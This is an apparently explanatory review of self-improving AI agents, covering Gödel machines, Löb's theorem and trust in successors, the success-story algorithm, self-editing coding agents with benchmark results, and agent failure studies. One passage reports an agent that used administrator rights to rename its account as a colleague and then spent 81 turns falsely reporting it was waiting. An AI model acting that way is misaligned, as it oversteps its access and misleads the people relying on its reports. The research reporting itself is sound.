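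The comparison also covers later rewrites. In *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009), Schmidhuber argues that the machine avoids changes that would lead to harmful ones later, because the utility of a change includes the effects of everything that follows from it. He concludes that this collapses all the levels of "improving how one improves" into one. That would end the regress of metareasoning inside the agent, though a designer still has to choose the first proof searcher and its share of the time.

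The machine may rewrite its utility function, but only if it can prove that the change is better according to the current one. It therefore has no reason to adopt a function that assigns enormous rewards to doing nothing. Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version of the target theorem, in which the machine switches as soon as it can prove that the change will do no harm.

### How the remaining horizon enters

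The Gödel machine doesn't need a separate formula for the time it has left, because its utility counts rewards only up to the end of its life. Suppose the factory can keep its old rule, which makes 100 parts an hour, or lose an hour of production switching to one that makes 110, and no better rule will become available. With 12 hours left, switching yields 1,210 parts instead of 1,200. With 10 hours left, it yields 990 instead of 1,000, so no sound proof could show that switching is better.

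In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine expects to run for 100 years and might prove that it should spend the first 10 building faster hardware. In another, an agent with an empty fridge has half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that it should leave now and decide the details on the way. Schmidhuber expects that limited rewrites like this one will often be easier to justify than complete ones.

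One of the simplest changes the machine can make is to adjust how much time the initial policy and the proof searcher each get, leaving both as they are. Suppose the factory has 20 hours left, and proof search takes a tenth of the processor. Giving that tenth back to execution would raise the line's output from 90 to 100 parts an hour, a gain of 200 parts. If the machine can prove that future rewrites have an expected value of less than 200 parts, it should stop searching. Schmidhuber mentions environments where the best policy is to repeat one simple action forever, in which case the machine may delete its proof searcher.

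Hutter's algorithm can't change its division of time into 10%, 10% and 80%. It also has to prove that a program works for every possible input, even if only one input matters, whereas a Gödel machine has to prove only what is relevant to its own utility. However, until a Gödel machine finds its first proof, it can spend only the fixed fraction of time its designer chose on proof search.

### What the guarantee depends on

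The optimality theorem applies only to switches for which the machine has found a proof. The machine may never find one, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will improve. Gödel showed that any consistent system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unproven, so the machine has to ignore some real improvements however much time it has. Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments and goals for which no target theorem has a proof. A machine with limited time and memory will also miss proofs that exist but are too long or too hard to find.

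If the machine finds no proof, the initial policy keeps its original share of the time, and the time spent on proof search brings no benefit. Schmidhuber writes that a Gödel machine will never do worse than its initial policy. This is true of the policy running on its original share, but the same policy would run faster with the whole processor. If proof search takes a tenth of the time, the difference is again a factor of up to 1.11.

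Proving any target theorem also requires an upper limit on the value of continuing the search, because the machine has to show that nothing it could still find would make waiting better than switching now. This is easier if the rewrite keeps the proof searcher, since the new program can then find most of what the old one could. It is much harder if the rewrite would end the search. The machine only has to prove which choice has the higher utility, without calculating either utility exactly.

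Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false, and false axioms can lead the machine to make harmful changes to itself. If the axioms state that customers will always order the same mix of parts, the machine may prove that it should delete its routine for handling new orders. The proof would be valid, but the factory would lack a routine it needed when the orders changed.

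In response to the worry that a Gödel machine may miss improvements it can't prove useful, Schmidhuber says that if nobody can prove a rewrite useful, "humans cannot do much either". Yet a manager who sees a new rule work well for a week will often adopt it without proving anything. A Gödel machine can use the same evidence, because its axioms include probability theory and it needs to prove only that the rule's *expected* value is higher. To do so, it needs axioms that state how likely different environments are, and a proof that combines them with everything it has observed. The manager can adopt the rule without such axioms or a proof, but has no guarantee that its expected value is higher.

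*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes proving that a rewrite raises utility from proving that the agent can now solve problems that were beyond its resources. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) claims that the Gödel machine is equivalent to a procedure by which language models improve themselves, and that its optimality guarantee therefore carries over. If so, that procedure also needs a proof.

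### Trusting a successor

An agent that rewrites itself usually wants its successor to make further decisions, including ones the agent hasn't foreseen. Suppose the factory program changes its rules only when it can prove that the change won't damage the machines. It considers a rewrite that searches for proofs more quickly and follows the same safety rule. To approve the rewrite, it wants to prove that whatever its successor does will be safe. The successor will act on anything it can prove safe, so the program has to establish this:

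If the successor can prove that a change is safe, then the change is safe.

This seems obvious, since both use the same proof system and the program already acts on its own proofs. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents the program from proving it in general. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives its symbolic form. For a proof system Σ at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic, and any statement X:

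if Σ ⊢ (Prov(X) → X), then Σ ⊢ X

The symbol ⊢ means "proves", and Prov(X) means that Σ can prove X. If Σ can prove "if Σ can prove X, then X is true", it can already prove X.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result about consistency:

1. Suppose Σ proves that if X is provable, X is true.
2. Add "X is false" to Σ as a new axiom. The enlarged system can now prove that Σ does not prove X.
3. If Σ does not prove X, then adding "X is false" to Σ causes no contradiction. So the enlarged system has proved its own consistency.
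4. By Gödel's result, only an inconsistent system can do that. Adding "X is false" must therefore lead to a contradiction, which means that Σ proves X.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that, as a consequence, a proof system can't prove that its own proof of a statement would be correct unless it can already prove the statement. The factory program can show that its successor will be right about a particular change only if it can prove for itself that the change is safe. To approve the successor, it would have to examine every change the successor might make, which would leave little need for a successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem for self-modifying AI in 2013 and called it the *Löbian obstacle*.

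The obstacle seems to affect even one of Schmidhuber's simplest examples. He writes that it may be easy to prove that making part of the proof searcher twice as fast is worth the small delay. A faster searcher would find the same proofs sooner, but this raises utility only if acting on those proofs is good, and the machine can't prove in general that its own proofs lead to true conclusions. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) makes the same point about self-modifying machines, which can't affirm that even the reasoning they use before the change is sound.

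In this case, the machine may be able to avoid the problem simply by using the speed-up to run the same search in half the time and giving the saved time to execution. Later rewrites would then arrive at about the same time as before, so the machine wouldn't have to judge whether they were good, and it could prove the benefit of the extra execution directly. A machine limited to such changes would get faster but couldn't hand its judgement over to a better searcher.

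Logicians and AI researchers have proposed several more general solutions:

- **Use a weaker system each time.** A proof system can vouch for a weaker one, so each version of the agent could give its successor a slightly weaker system than its own. But the successor can then justify less than its predecessor could, and the agent can't repeat this indefinitely if its initial system has only a finite stock of extra strength.
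- **Limit what the successor may do.** *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests letting the successor look for proofs but not act on them. The original agent then has to judge only particular results, which is easier than vouching for all of them in advance. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean protecting some parts of its code from change. The Gödel machine would then lose the freedom to rewrite everything, on which Schmidhuber's design relies.
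- **Extend the proof system.** The same work also constructs formal systems that can affirm their own soundness in a restricted sense, and applies them to a machine that has to trust its successor, which has to trust the next one, and so on. Trusting successors too easily can cause a different failure, the procrastination paradox, in which every version leaves the work to the next.
- **Change the assumptions about knowledge.** *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents whose knowledge is always true but who don't always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem doesn't follow in this logic. But it is a logic of knowledge and belief, and an agent that acts on proofs in ordinary arithmetic would still face the obstacle.
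- **Replace proofs with estimates.** *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a method that estimates quantities from arguments and revises its estimates when it sees better ones. If such a method found an argument that a good argument for X existed, it could raise its estimate of X without seeing the second argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply, because the method never claims certainty, though this is a conjecture about a method that nobody had yet fully specified.

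The last approach gives up the Gödel machine's attractive guarantee that a proven switch can't be a mistake if the axioms are true. The system in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar exchange, accepting a change when statistical evidence shows an improvement on a chosen measure. It limits the risk of error over the whole series of changes rather than for each one separately. With a stricter limit, the system accepts fewer bad changes but misses more good ones or has to run more tests.

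### Whether anyone has built one

Nobody appears to have built a full Gödel machine. Schmidhuber argued in 2003 that people should build one, and listed what they would need, including a convenient formal language and a set of useful theorems to start from. In 2009 he acknowledged that automated theorem provers could not yet prove non-trivial theorems in reasonable time without human help at crucial points. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) still describes the Gödel machine as a theoretical system and notes that practical self-improving agents, such as coding agents that rewrite their own source code, use tests instead of proofs.

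Better theorem provers would solve only part of the problem. Someone would still have to write true axioms about the hardware, the environment and the goal, and nobody knows how to do that for most work outside mathematics. A Gödel machine is easiest to imagine in a small, fully specified setting, such as a program that speeds up its own sorting routine on a known processor. In the factory, the axioms would have to cover worn machines, late deliveries and customers who change their minds, and a proof could be no more reliable than those axioms.

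## Self-modifications judged by their results

Instead of looking for a proof, a self-modifying agent can change its program, measure the results, and then keep or undo the change. But measuring takes time, and the agent may credit the change with results that something else caused.

### The success-story algorithm

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, described a method of this kind for an agent that lives only once and can't go back to repeat an experiment. Their *success-story algorithm* treats learning as an action like any other, which takes time and may or may not lead to reward. Before each change to its strategy, the agent stores the parts it is about to replace. Occasionally it checks its changes:

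1. It finds its last checkpoint, where it recorded the time and its total reward so far, and calculates its average reward per unit of time since then.
2. It calculates the same average since the checkpoint before that, or since the start of its life if there is no earlier one.
3. If the first average is higher, it keeps the changes it has made since the last checkpoint and records a new checkpoint. Otherwise it undoes those changes, deletes the checkpoint, and repeats the comparison one checkpoint further back.

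After every check, the surviving checkpoints t<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>2</sub> and so on satisfy:

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t<sub>1</sub>))/(t − t<sub>1</sub>) < (R(t) − R(t<sub>2</sub>))/(t − t<sub>2</sub>) < …

Here R(t) is the total reward up to the present time t. The time the agent spends learning counts toward t, so it lowers the average reward that the agent's changes have to raise.

Suppose the factory makes 100 parts an hour for its first 100 hours. The program then records a checkpoint, stops the line for 10 hours, and finds a rule that raises output to 115 parts an hour. If the program runs a check at hour 150, the factory will have made 4,600 parts in the 50 hours since the checkpoint, or 92 an hour. The average over the factory's whole life is 97.3, so the program undoes the change, even though the new rule is better. If it ran the check at hour 200 instead, the average since the checkpoint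 would be 103.5 and the lifetime average 101.8, so the program would keep the rule. It would do the same at any time after about hour 177, when the extra 15 parts an hour have made up for the 1,000 parts lost during the search.

The timing of the checks therefore matters a lot. Schmidhuber and colleagues write that there is no good way to set it in advance, because nobody knows how long a reward will take to arrive. They suggest letting the agent learn when to run a check.

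Suppose the program keeps the first rule at hour 200 and stops the line for another 5 hours to make a second change. The table shows what a check at hour 300 would do, depending on how the line runs after the second change. All figures are in parts per hour.

| Output after the second change | Average since the second search began | Average since the first search began | Average over the factory's life | Result of the check |
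|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 106.4 | 105.0 | 103.3 | Keeps both changes |
| 105 | 99.8 | 101.6 | 101.1 | Undoes the second |
| 95 | 90.3 | 96.9 | 97.9 | Undoes both |

In the first row, the program keeps a rule that is worse than the one it replaced, because the 10 hours spent on the first search lower the average that the new rule has to beat. In the last row, the program discards a good rule along with a bad one, because the good rule's average includes the poor hours under the bad rule.

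The same accounting has the advantage of crediting changes that help only later. If a change made the line no faster but helped the program find better rules later, it would receive part of the reward from those rules, and the algorithm could keep it for that reason. The algorithm thus gives some weight to metaproductivity, the quality of an agent's later self-modified descendants.

The learning method can also be part of the strategy, so the agent can change how often and by what method it learns, then judge those changes by the same check. This means no designer has to fix the split. However, Schmidhuber and colleagues don't promise that the agent will find the best strategy or improve at any particular speed. An agent could satisfy the condition by never changing anything. And since its life never restarts, it has only one stretch of experience by which to judge each change, so a run of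 good orders can make a useless rule look successful.

Schmidhuber and colleagues combined the algorithm with a version of Levin search that learned from earlier problems, and reported much shorter searches on a series of increasingly complex tasks. But the 2020 review *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* noted that researchers had not yet scaled self-modifying policies to modern deep neural networks.

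### Coding agents that edit themselves

More recent systems change the program around the neural network and leave the network itself alone. A coding agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, the code that gives the model its instructions, lets it read and edit files, and handles errors. Because the harness is code, the agent can edit it with the skills it uses for other programming.

The best-known of these systems is the Darwin Gödel Machine. It keeps an archive of working variants and repeats three steps:

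1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring variants that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent edits a copy of itself.
3. The system tests the copy on a few programming tasks, then on more if it does well enough, and adds it to the archive.

The success-story algorithm returns to an old strategy only after a new one fails, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine can return to any old variant at any time and start a new line of descent from it.

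*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system raised its score on SWE-bench, a test that uses real problems from public software projects, from 20.0% to 50.0%. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same system went from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, another programming test. It also explains that the system could not change the procedure, written by the researchers, that uses the test results and the agent's code to generate instructions for the agent's next improvement.

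The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) also edits its own code and favours variants with high test scores. Both systems test each new variant on several tasks as soon as they make it.

### Dividing effort between making variants and testing them

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this fixed sequence wastes effort. Even when a new variant has failed nine tasks in a row, the next test goes to it rather than to an older variant that has solved a few. Their own system, also a coding agent that edits its harness, decides at every step whether to make another variant or test an existing one on one more task.

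The system makes a new variant whenever N<sup>0.6</sup> is at least as large as the number of variants it already has, where N is the number of tests so far. It has about 16 variants after 100 tests and about 55 after 800. It therefore runs more tests per new variant as it goes on, about 11 around the 100th test and about 24 around the 800th.

When the system tests, it favours variants that have done well so far. It uses Thompson sampling, drawing a random plausible success rate for each variant based on its results and picking the variant with the highest draw. A variant with few results has a wide range of plausible rates, so it still has a chance of being picked. As the budget runs out, the system gives existing results more weight. Each result counts double with half the budget left, and ten times with a tenth left. This shifts testing away from uncertain variants, because learning about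 them is worth less when there is little time left to build on it.

### Why the best scorer may be the wrong parent

The system also has to choose which variant to modify next. The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA choose mainly by the variants' own scores, but Wang and colleagues found that a variant's current score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be.

They borrowed a term from the biologist Julian Huxley, for whom a *clade* was an ancestor together with all its descendants. A variant's *clade metaproductivity* is the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to reach by the end of the search:

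CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], over every a′ in the clade of a

U is the share of tasks an agent solves. Since nobody can know this value in advance, the system estimates it by pooling the test results of everyone in the clade so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tests passed in the clade / tests run in the clade

Suppose variant A has passed 6 of its 10 tests, and its descendants have passed 20 of 50. Variant B has passed 4 of 10, and its descendants have passed 30 of 50. A has the higher score of its own, 60% against 40%, but B has the higher pooled estimate, 57% (34 of 60) against 43% (26 of 60), so the system would usually modify B next. A new variant has no descendants yet, so its estimate is its own score. The method can therefore identify a productive family only after some of its members have been tested.

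To test the estimate, Wang and colleagues used finished searches to compare each system's measure of a variant with the best score among that variant's later descendants. To keep the comparison fair, they left the branch containing the best descendant out of the pooled estimate. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. In the weighted figures, variants with more test results count more.

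| Measure used by | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The pooled estimate did better in every column, though in the unweighted SWE-bench figures its lead over SICA's measure is small.

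Wang and colleagues then ran all three systems from the same initial agent, with the same language models and 800 tests each.

| System | Score on 60 SWE-bench tasks (initially 40.0%) | CPU-hours | Score on Polyglot (initially 20.3%) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

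On SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 tasks to the Darwin Gödel Machine's 32 and used 2.38 times fewer CPU-hours. Better choices of parent don't account for all of the reduction in time. All three systems were allowed the same number of tests, and Wang and colleagues expected the Huxley-Gödel Machine to need less time partly because it starts a new job whenever a processor becomes free.

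After 360 of its 800 tests on SWE-bench, or 45% of its budget, SICA kept trying to send its language model more text than the model could accept. According to the 2025 version of *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, these errors prevented any further self-modification. SICA had gained 10 points by then, and it gained no more from the rest of its budget. It didn't have this problem on Polyglot.

In a larger run with 8,000 tests on the full set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised its score from 53.2% to 61.4%. That was higher than the score of any human-designed agent using the same language model, GPT-5 mini, on the public leaderboard.

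### Editing the part that makes improvements

A Darwin Gödel Machine that gets better at programming also gets better at editing itself, because editing itself is a programming task. Getting better at writing poetry doesn't by itself make an agent better at self-editing. Zhang and colleagues therefore built *hyperagents*, which combine the part that does the task and the part that makes modifications in one program that can edit all of itself.

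A hyperagent can change its instructions, tools, memory, error handling and how often it calls the language model. It can't change the language model, the tasks, the scoring or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, it also can't change how the system chooses parents.

The researchers estimate that a run of 100 rounds uses about 83.6 million tokens. Making variants takes 33 million, and testing them on two kinds of task takes 50.6 million, or about 60% of the tokens used for revision. This share depends on the task, because fully testing a variant takes half a million tokens for reviewing research papers but only 110,000 for grading mathematics.

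Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Zhang and colleagues also tested them on predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and on writing the reward functions used to train a simulated robot. The table shows the median score of five runs on tasks held back for the final test.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
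| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, with the improving part fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The initial agent scored zero on paper review because it answered in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning how to submit an answer. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant. The gap was larger between hyperagents that could edit the part of themselves that makes improvements and those that couldn't. Many of the lineages that led to the best agents included variants that scored worse than their parents, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding about present scores.

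One hyperagent wrote rules into its own code for adjusting its search to the number of rounds remaining, which the system passes on at each round. With more than five rounds left, it was to consider fundamental changes to its design; with three to five, to refine what it had and fix known faults; and with two or fewer, to make only critical repairs and changes that were very likely to work. Nobody had asked for these rules, which follow the same logic as the factory's choice to improve first and produce later. They change the kind of revision the agent attempts, but not how much it revises. Zhang and colleagues give the code as an example and don't measure whether it helped.

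### Improving without test scores

If testing takes more than half of the budget, leaving it out might save a lot of computation. Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) tried this in *SelfSearch*. Their agent sees no benchmark tasks or scores while it modifies itself. It reads detailed records of its earlier self-modification attempts, looks for places where it struggled, and edits its harness to deal with them. It can still run small checks to make sure an edit works. It can change any of its own code, but a fixed program outside that code controls the language model and the limits on computation.

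The researchers ran one search with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and one with DeepSeek's V4 models. Each search ran for ten generations with two lines of descent. Agents in one line were told to add missing abilities, and agents in the other to get better at changing their approach when something went wrong. The researchers tested the final agents only after the searches ended. The table shows the percentage of tasks these agents solved.

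| Test | Models | Initial agent | "Abilities" line | "Approach" line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 120 tasks | GPT | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 120 tasks | DeepSeek | 81.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, 60 tasks | GPT | 53.3 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, 60 tasks | DeepSeek | 68.3 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks | GPT | 43.8 | 55.1 | 44.9 |
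| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks | DeepSeek | 65.2 | 73.0 | 71.9 |

The search cost $6.52 with GPT and $4.03 with DeepSeek. Two comparison methods that tested each revision on ten tasks cost between $7.53 and $12.35 and gave broadly similar results. Skipping the tests saves money, but then nobody knows which line of agents has improved. One of the two DeepSeek agents got slightly worse on the multilingual tasks, and someone who wanted the better one would still have to pay for tests. The $4.03 also presumably excludes the cost of the pilot searches the researchers used to refine their instructions.

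Yang and colleagues tested whether having each improved agent make the next improvement affected the results. When the initial agent made all the edits instead, the average score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 76.2% to 74.6% with GPT and from 86.7% to 83.8% with DeepSeek. On 120 tasks, those drops equal about 2 tasks for GPT and 3.5 for DeepSeek. Removing the records of earlier attempts had a similar effect.

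An agent that learns from its own revisions may get better mainly at revising itself. In both GPT lines, four of the last five generations built or refined a tool for reading records of earlier edits, but the final agents never used it on any of the 269 benchmark tasks. Other tools were useful both for self-revision and for the benchmark. For example, the GPT agents used a tool for viewing selected lines of a file on about 40% of the tasks.

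### Which gains carry over

A self-modified agent might have improved only by adapting to its test. To check for this, Wang and colleagues tested the best agent from their large run on 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks outside its training set. It solved about 83 of them (40.1%), while its original ancestor solved about 72 (34.8%). This is good evidence that the gain carried over to new tasks of the same kind. However, the agent solved only about one more task than SWE-agent, a leading human-designed harness.

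Harnesses improved with one language model also seem to work with others. Those that Yang and colleagues found by searching with GPT raised a DeepSeek model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 81.7% to 83.3% and 85.0%. Those found by searching with DeepSeek raised a GPT model's score from 75.0% to 79.2% and 76.7%.

Moving an agent to a different kind of work is harder. Zhang and colleagues took agents from the paper-review and robot runs and had them build graders for olympiad mathematics, keeping the part that makes improvements fixed. After 50 rounds, the hyperagents' graders scored 0.630, while those built by the initial agent and by the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine scored zero. Transferring only the hyperagents' improving part gave a gain of 0.620, compared with 0.100 for only the part that did the tasks, so the hyperagents mostly carried over skill at making improvements.

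That skill seems to have saved time without raising the final level much. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system on mathematics for 200 rounds, with the improving part again allowed to change. It reached 0.640 when it started from the transferred agents and 0.610 when it started from the initial one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Such a head start is most valuable to an agent with little time left.

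Later studies partly check the Darwin Gödel Machine's reported results. In Wang and colleagues' rerun, it gained 13.3 points on SWE-bench and 6.8 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 16.5 in the original reports. Yang and colleagues tested a similar archive search, limited to ten revisions and starting from an agent based on the original code. It gained 4.6 points on SWE-bench Verified with DeepSeek's models and nothing with OpenAI's. These studies aren't exact replications, because they used other language models, task sets and budgets, and mostly started from better agents with less room to improve. They support the claim that such agents can improve themselves, but the size of the gain remains very uncertain.

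### Who decides when to stop

In all these experiments with coding agents, researchers fixed the amount of revision in advance, at 800 tests, 100 rounds or ten generations. No agent could decide that more revision wasn't worthwhile and start work. The systems divided a fixed revision budget between making variants and testing them, rather than dividing computation between revising themselves and working on their tasks.

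We can roughly estimate from Yang and colleagues' figures when the revision would pay for itself. On the multilingual tasks, one DeepSeek agent's average cost per task fell from $0.0521 to $0.0332, so it would recover the $4.03 spent on the search after about 213 tasks. On Terminal-Bench, where it saved half a cent per task, it would need about 790 tasks. The more successful GPT agent became slightly more expensive to run on Terminal-Bench, so its search could pay off only through the additional tasks it solved.

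These agents also faced no cost of delay, because they had no other work to do while they modified themselves. Wang and colleagues make this explicit in a theorem. They prove that an agent that knew the true clade metaproductivity of every variant could make the same choices as a Gödel machine, provided that:

- only the final agent's score counts, and nothing earned during the search does;
- the agent can repeat any test under the same conditions;
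- finding proofs uses none of the budget;
- every self-modification uses the same amount of it.

The factory program meets none of these conditions. It earns its reward while it searches, it can't rerun a past day with a different rule, and some rewrites take much longer than others. The success-story algorithm was designed for such an agent, so it counts the time the agent spends learning.

Most of the improvement also happens before anyone uses the agent. Yang and colleagues, for instance, froze their agents before testing them. A frozen agent can't respond if its tasks later change, unless someone starts another search. Yang and colleagues mention an exception, Live-SWE-agent, which can edit its harness in the middle of a task. An agent that does this has less time for the task itself.

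## What goes wrong when the current strategy gets nearly all the computation

An agent that can no longer change after its last improvement gives all its computation to execution. That is the best split while its strategy suits its work, which is why bold agents did well in Tileworld when the world changed slowly. When the strategy doesn't suit the work, the agent can fail in three ways:

- **It doesn't notice that its strategy has stopped working.** A new mix of orders jams the factory's line, but the program never compares this week's output with last week's.
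- **It notices but has no alternative.** The program detects the fall in output and keeps using its rule, because it has never worked out another one.
- **It never gathers the evidence that would show a better strategy.** The line makes a steady 100 parts an hour, and nothing in the records shows that an untried rule would make 130.

More thinking can help an agent notice a failure or devise another plan, but it can't supply facts about a rule the factory has never run.

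### Overlooking evidence of failure

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent used its administrator rights in the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

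They also examined 95 failed runs of six systems in which several language-model agents work together. The first error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those (about 60 of the 95 runs) no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged some problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. A language model annotated the runs. Because the sample contains only failures, the figures don't measure how often runs fail.

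Early errors can matter a great deal even when the agent has many steps left. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested planning methods on questions that an agent answers by following links between facts. The methods all did equally well when forced to take a correct first step, and all failed when forced to take a misleading one.

Agents can also collect the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, gave seven language models 60 artificial gene networks, each with one hidden fault. The agents could alter genes and observe the effects before naming the fault. Where the available experiments could separate the true fault from a rival explanation, the agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but they named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. One agent tested its favoured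 gene in three ways, got evidence against it each time, and still named it 14 experiments later.

Running more experiments didn't help. Sessions with more experiments than the same model's median succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. The models seem to have difficulty working out what each explanation predicts. When Gogleva and colleagues gave them the record of a session, two rival explanations and the results each one predicted, the models chose correctly 88–100% of the time, but this fell to 51–74% when they had to work out the predictions themselves. So giving revision a larger share of computation may achieve little if the agent spends it on collecting more results.

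An agent can reach its goal even when its explanation is wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 medium-difficulty networks to health but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. It could fix a network without finding the fault because changing a gene further along the chain can make up for it.

Other tests of science agents found the same reluctance to revise. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) removed the data that supported the correct answers to a set of biology questions. The agents noticed that the data were missing, yet the Claude agents still got 77% of the benchmark's credit. Reversing the data often didn't change the answers either. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict known biology, but most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. In an example from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), an agent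 running a molecular simulation mistook a folder for a file and blamed the heating rate for the problem. It encountered three errors but revised none of its six hypotheses.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, measured how much the visibility of a failure matters. They built 400 tasks in which an agent had to use several software tools in order, and made selected tools fail. Visible faults produced an error message, while silent ones produced correctly formatted data with wrong content, such as a negative stock count. Temporary faults disappeared if the agent tried again, while permanent ones required it to find another route or, if there was none, to stop. They also tried warning the agents that tools might fail and explaining how to recover. The table shows the percentage of tasks that two of the nine models completed.

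| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude, with warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 76.3 | 71.3 | 68.8 |
| Visible, temporary | 49.0 | 75.5 | 59.8 | 65.3 |
| Visible, permanent | 27.0 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| Silent, temporary | 5.8 | 27.8 | 6.8 | 43.3 |
| Silent, permanent | 6.0 | 25.3 | 9.0 | 34.0 |

The warning raised success on silent faults roughly fourfold or more, so the models could detect many of these faults but usually didn't look for them. Among models with public weights, larger ones were much better at tasks without faults but only slightly better at recovering from faults.

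### Repeating a plan that has failed

An agent that gets an error message doesn't have to detect the failure itself, but it still has to find something else to do. When it got this warning, Claude completed 75.5% of the tasks where it only had to retry a tool and 39.5% of those where the tool never worked again.

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with 830 questions that an agent could answer by calling functions from a library of 4,450. Each question had at least two separate solutions, and the researchers disabled the first one the agent tried, which left at least one that worked. All the models they tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did worse with this fault than without it. Adding irrelevant functions made the backup harder to find. The permanent faults in the table show that newer models have the same difficulty.

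Agents often repeat what they have just done instead of looking for another route. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) counted a *loop* whenever an agent called a tool with the same inputs as before and got the same result. On CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, the small model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it could see its full history, and in 57.3% when the software around it summarised older steps to save space.

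All six models compared failed more often in runs with loops. Qwen3-8B failed 85% of its looping runs and 68% of the others, while Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others. Harder tasks may explain part of the difference by causing both loops and failures. But the loops also waste effort, since Qwen3-8B took 10.5 more actions on average in runs that contained them.

Forgetting explains some of the repetition. Chen and colleagues removed the record of the latest tool call at 300 points in Qwen3-8B's runs. The model then repeated the call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was left in. But in a quarter of the runs with summaries, the model repeated a call that was still in its context word for word.

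Very small models can become more likely to repeat a failed action when they can see a record of it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. When the models had four possible actions, the probability of choosing the one that failed was 6% before they saw it fail and 54% afterward. Most of the increase came from having the failed action's text in view, because the models tended to copy it. Telling them not to repeat themselves didn't reduce this effect, but replacing the action's text with a description of what went wrong removed about three quarters of it. Deleting the failed attempt led to the most repetition, because it returned the models to the situation in which they had made the mistake. These models are far smaller than most agents in use, and the tendency to copy was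 weaker in the larger models tested.

Stopping an agent from repeating itself doesn't give it a better plan. Chen and colleagues compared several ways to stop Qwen3-8B from repeating itself, including their own training method, DeLoop. DeLoop uses each repeated action as an example of what to avoid, and the agent's next action that isn't a repeat as an example of what to do.

| Remedy | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
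|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Blocking exact repeats | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Asking the agent to reflect when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
| DeLoop, with examples from other kinds of task | 10.1% | 30.3% | 5.9 |

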